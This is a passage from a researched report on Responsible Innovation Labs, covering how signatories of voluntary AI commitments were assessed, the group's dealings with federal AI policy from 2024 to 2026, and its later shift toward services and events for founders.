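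Inflection is also the company known to have signed both sets of commitments, so its result is the closest available assessment of an RIL signatory. It earned no points for red-teaming or for the security of model weights. Four of its eleven points came from the watermarking pledge, on which Wang and colleagues gave full marks to companies that make no audio or image models. They also report that when *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven July signatories about their progress in 2024, only Inflection did not respond.

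Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which they list among eleven companies that scored zero but give full marks in their table. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that earned a point. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements that gave the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute access to their models.

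A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Apart from the reports on new models, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. High scores can mislead too. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show what companies would have done without signing.

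Nobody seems to have run a comparable check on RIL's signatories, and RIL lists no progress report among its published resources. Adams names one startup that has used parts of the framework, Humanitas, which makes AI tools for nonprofits. RIL chose that example itself for a joint conference session.

The closest outside evidence is a survey of ten large venture funds and two startup accelerators that invest in generative AI. Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) announced the results a month after RIL's launch. According to Amnesty International USA, the researchers reviewed each firm's public policies and then wrote to its general counsel or senior partners. Only one of the twelve said it checked for human rights issues before investing. Only one supported its portfolio companies on responsible technology, and two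 more were setting up such support.

General Catalyst and Insight Partners were both in the survey and had signed RIL's text, so at least one of them reported no human rights checks, and at least one wasn't yet giving its companies the kind of support that signatories had just promised to encourage. However, the signatures were only weeks old, and human rights due diligence is a different standard from RIL's. Checking properly whether signatories follow through would be difficult even now, because due diligence is private and encouragement produces few documents. Value statements and model cards are public when they exist, so a researcher could at least count how many of the signatories' portfolio companies have published them.

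## Dealings with Washington from 2024 to 2026

RIL made its next known approach to the Commerce Department on 2 February 2024, eleven weeks after the launch, when it filed a comment with NIST. NIST had asked the public how it should carry out its duties under Executive Order 14110. It wanted advice on red-teaming, the risks of generative AI, AI-generated content and global technical standards, and accepted comments of up to 25 pages.

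NIST lists about 240 comments, including one from RIL. The text of RIL's comment has not been found, so what RIL asked for is unknown, and it may not have mentioned the startup commitments.

The filing shows that RIL wanted the government to consider its views, but not that it had special access. Most of the other comments also arrived on the day of the deadline, from groups as different as OpenAI, Greenpeace and a nurses' union. RIL had more direct contact in 2023, when it held talks with Biden administration officials, but there is no public account of similar talks in 2024.

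RIL also held an AI policy roundtable around this time. The index in RIL's *Artificial Intelligence* lists a 9 February newsletter with takeaways from the discussion, but does not list the participants. The weekly AI updates stopped five weeks later.

### Membership of NIST's AI consortium

An outside group that wanted to work with NIST on AI could apply to join the AI Safety Institute Consortium, in which companies, universities and nonprofits help the agency develop ways to test and measure AI systems. RIL is on neither the first member list, which NIST published in February 2024, nor the current one, which NIST last updated on 20 October 2026. The Responsible AI Institute, which is on the first list, is a different organization.

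Small organizations could join. Both lists include Credo AI, whose Navrina Singh sat in RIL's working group, and Inflection AI, which signed the startup commitments. But NIST looks for members with technical capabilities and has them sign a research agreement. RIL mostly writes guidance and runs events, so it may never have applied.

RIL kept using the department's name. In a 2024 proposal for a conference session, Adams wrote that RIL had launched its framework "with support from the Department of Commerce and 100+ signatories". "Support" is vaguer than "feedback", the word both sides used in 2023, and could make the department's role sound bigger than it was. The proposal mentions no help from the department after the launch.

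### Bansal's case for startups

Before the November 2024 election, Bansal argued in FedScoop's *AI's future depends on who's at the table* that the main question in federal AI policy would be who wrote the rules, whoever won. He complained that "right now, Big Tech is the only voice in the room," and wanted startup founders to have a say.

Bansal's figures came partly from RIL's analysis of data from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics. In 2022 the technology industry's five biggest lobbying operations cost $76 million in total. The five-year averages were $69 million and 92 lobbyists. Bansal also wrote that AI lobbying grew by 185% from 2022 to 2023, but he didn't say whether he was measuring money, lobbyists or organizations. The spending figures cover lobbying on all issues, including taxes and antitrust, so they are better evidence of the companies' general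 influence in Washington than of their influence on AI rules.

Bansal's evidence about who got invited is more relevant. He calculated that more than 80% of the corporate voices in the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings on AI policy, represented Big Tech and other large companies. He also wrote that the Department of Homeland Security's 22-member AI Safety and Security Board, which advised on AI in critical infrastructure, did not have "a single startup voice". The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were both on that board, so this is true only if neither company counted as a startup. But Bansal was mainly concerned with early-stage companies, and neither was one by 2024.

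RIL and many small companies had sent NIST comments that February, so calling Big Tech "the only voice" is an overstatement. But a seat on a 22-member board gives a company much more influence than one comment among 240.

Bansal thought this imbalance would lead to bad rules. He argued that large companies can cope with legal ambiguity and push for regulation they can afford, while startups can't manage either. He also argued that the United States wouldn't beat China at AI if a few big companies dominated. To appeal to lawmakers' local interests, he pointed out that many startups were growing up in places like Pittsburgh and Salt Lake City.

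He wrote that "permissionless does not mean reflexively anti-guardrail", meaning that startups could want freedom to experiment and still accept some limits. He asked policymakers to promote responsible innovation through standards, transparency and "market mechanisms" as well as rules, but didn't explain what those mechanisms would be.

One candidate is an investor who asks about a startup's AI testing before funding it, which is roughly what RIL's signatories had promised to do. The article never mentions the startup commitments or the Commerce Department's feedback on them, so Bansal missed an easy chance to present the commitments to federal readers as a model. He may not have wanted to tie an argument meant for whoever won the election to the Biden administration.

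In a podcast interview that October, Bansal put more of the blame on regulation. According to the summary of Tech Can't Save Us' *US Election Special with Gaurab Bansal, Executive Director of Responsible Innovation Labs* (2024), he attributed the gap between responsible innovation in theory and in practice largely to complex regulations and shifting politics. The interview also covered how effective altruism has influenced policymakers. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much research on AI risk.

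RIL's publications treated the 2024 election mainly as a business risk. In April 2024 RIL released a playbook to help technology companies through the campaign season. "2024 US Election Takeaways for Startups", published on 5 December, offered trends to watch and actions to consider under a new administration. Like RIL's 2022 memo on the AI Bill of Rights, these publications explained Washington to founders and made no requests of the government.

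### Federal policy under the second Trump administration

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than a year after RIL commented on it. The startup commitments were a private document, so the revocation had no direct effect on them. But Raimondo had presented them as part of Biden's wider approach to AI, and much of that approach was gone. RIL doesn't seem to have published a response to the revocation.

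The new administration then asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. On 24 April 2025 it published the more than 10,000 comments it had received, according to Jenner & Block's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). No comment from RIL has been found, though one would be easy to miss among so many.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July 2025, argued that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It recommended asking businesses which federal regulations held AI back, and withholding AI-related federal funding from states with burdensome AI rules. The House Science Committee (2026) described the plan's aim as advancing "American dominance" in AI.

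Like Biden's order, the plan had something for startups. According to *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, the plan called for the government to work with industry and connect researchers to resources, and the White House promoted this cooperation as good for smaller businesses and startups. The plan has no counterpart to RIL's commitments, and there is no sign that RIL helped write it.

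The Commerce Department also renamed two bodies it had set up under Biden. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, announced a new focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and invited new members.

One of the consortium's six task groups will write templates for documenting AI models, datasets and systems. RIL had relevant experience, having recommended model cards to startups in 2023, and NIST was accepting qualified applicants first come, first served. The October 2026 member list suggests that RIL either didn't apply or hadn't completed the process. Nothing connects RIL to either renaming. NIST's consortium announcement includes no program specifically for startups.

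In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the resulting system as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Like the White House commitments, the framework is aimed at companies with the most capable models, so a startup that builds on another company's model would normally have nothing to submit. Neither RIL nor the government appears to have proposed a version for startups.

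### RIL's turn toward founders

RIL's work moved away from standards and toward services for founders. In 2025 it joined forces with the Startups and Society Initiative, which made free tools for founders and had co-hosted a summit with RIL. The Initiative described RIL's work as coaching, practical frameworks and community, and said RIL was developing "a consortium of startups to influence how tech shapes society". Such a consortium could have given startups the voice in policy that Bansal wanted, but there is no public sign that it started.

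RIL's mission statement changed too. In 2023 the MacArthur Foundation recorded RIL's aim as making responsibility "an essential mindset and operational norm" among fast-growing technology companies and their investors. The newer version, on the ratings site Charity Navigator, is about helping "high-performing startups drive competitive advantage while advancing human flourishing" and avoiding harm to people, communities and the planet. It no longer mentions investors, and it puts competitive advantage first. By January 2026 RIL was calling the benefit to society "a downstream outcome" of stronger products and healthier profits in an event announcement, *AI + Workforce Matters*.

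This is more a change of emphasis than of belief. In its 2022 tax filing, RIL had already promised to show that responsible innovation "leads to value creation", according to Impala's copy. Politics may have influenced the new wording, since the Startups and Society Initiative wrote that responsible innovation was "even being attacked". In that climate, founders might have been more receptive to an argument about winning customers.

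RIL still worked on policy, but now mostly through invitation-only events. In July 2025 it brought more than 60 founders, investors and others to San Francisco to discuss AI and work. The speakers included Jake Sullivan, formerly Biden's national security adviser, and Seth Harris, a former acting labor secretary. In the invitation, *AI Builders*, RIL told founders that "proactive policy engagement prevents regulatory friction". It also mentioned informing policies that support worker retraining, one of the few specific policy aims in its public material from these years.

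The EDGES summit followed in San Francisco that September. Most speakers listed in Responsible Innovation Labs' *EDGES by RIL* were founders or investors, and the program treated regulation, like geopolitics and scale, as something a growing company has to deal with. The main exception was the closing keynote, a video interview in which Bansal asked Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, how Congress was approaching AI.

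According to Goldfisher's *From Qualcomm Roots to Capitol Hill* (2025), Jacobs wanted general principles such as safety and transparency, and she wanted agencies to apply existing laws when AI makes decisions about housing or jobs. Applying those laws would affect a startup that sells a hiring tool more than any rule for frontier models would. She also thought startups should help shape the rules, as Bansal had argued a year earlier, and she called the choice between safety and innovation "a false dichotomy". Bansal told Goldfisher afterwards that new startups could stand out by showing they were trustworthy, because the rest of the world was tired of defaulting to American technology.

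RIL brought its work on AI and jobs to Washington with a symposium on 14 January 2026, which it said would shift the conversation to federal policy. The announcement listed Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, as a confirmed speaker, along with Harris and Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. RIL said it would name more speakers later, but the announcement listed no serving official from the executive branch. No report of the event appears to be public, so it isn't clear who else came or whether Kelly spoke.

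In 2023 RIL dealt with a federal department and shared a launch with its secretary. Its known contacts in 2025 and 2026 were former officials and two members of Congress, both from the party out of power. No meeting with the second Trump administration has come to light, but a federal official could have attended either of RIL's workforce symposiums without this becoming public. RIL ran both under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it or who was there.

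RIL's latest known activity is another event under the same rule, a discussion of data centers and energy infrastructure planned for 22 June 2026 in San Francisco. RIL's *How We Build* announced the event and offered places to civil society groups that work on energy, land use and the effects on local communities.

RIL paid for its work in this period partly with a grant from the Ford Foundation, which approved $500,000 in general support in March 2025, as much as its two 2023 grants combined. The grant ends in December 2026 and averages about $270,000 a year, roughly a quarter of what RIL spent in 2024. RIL's net assets at the end of 2024 exceeded a year's spending, so the end of the grant probably won't threaten its survival.
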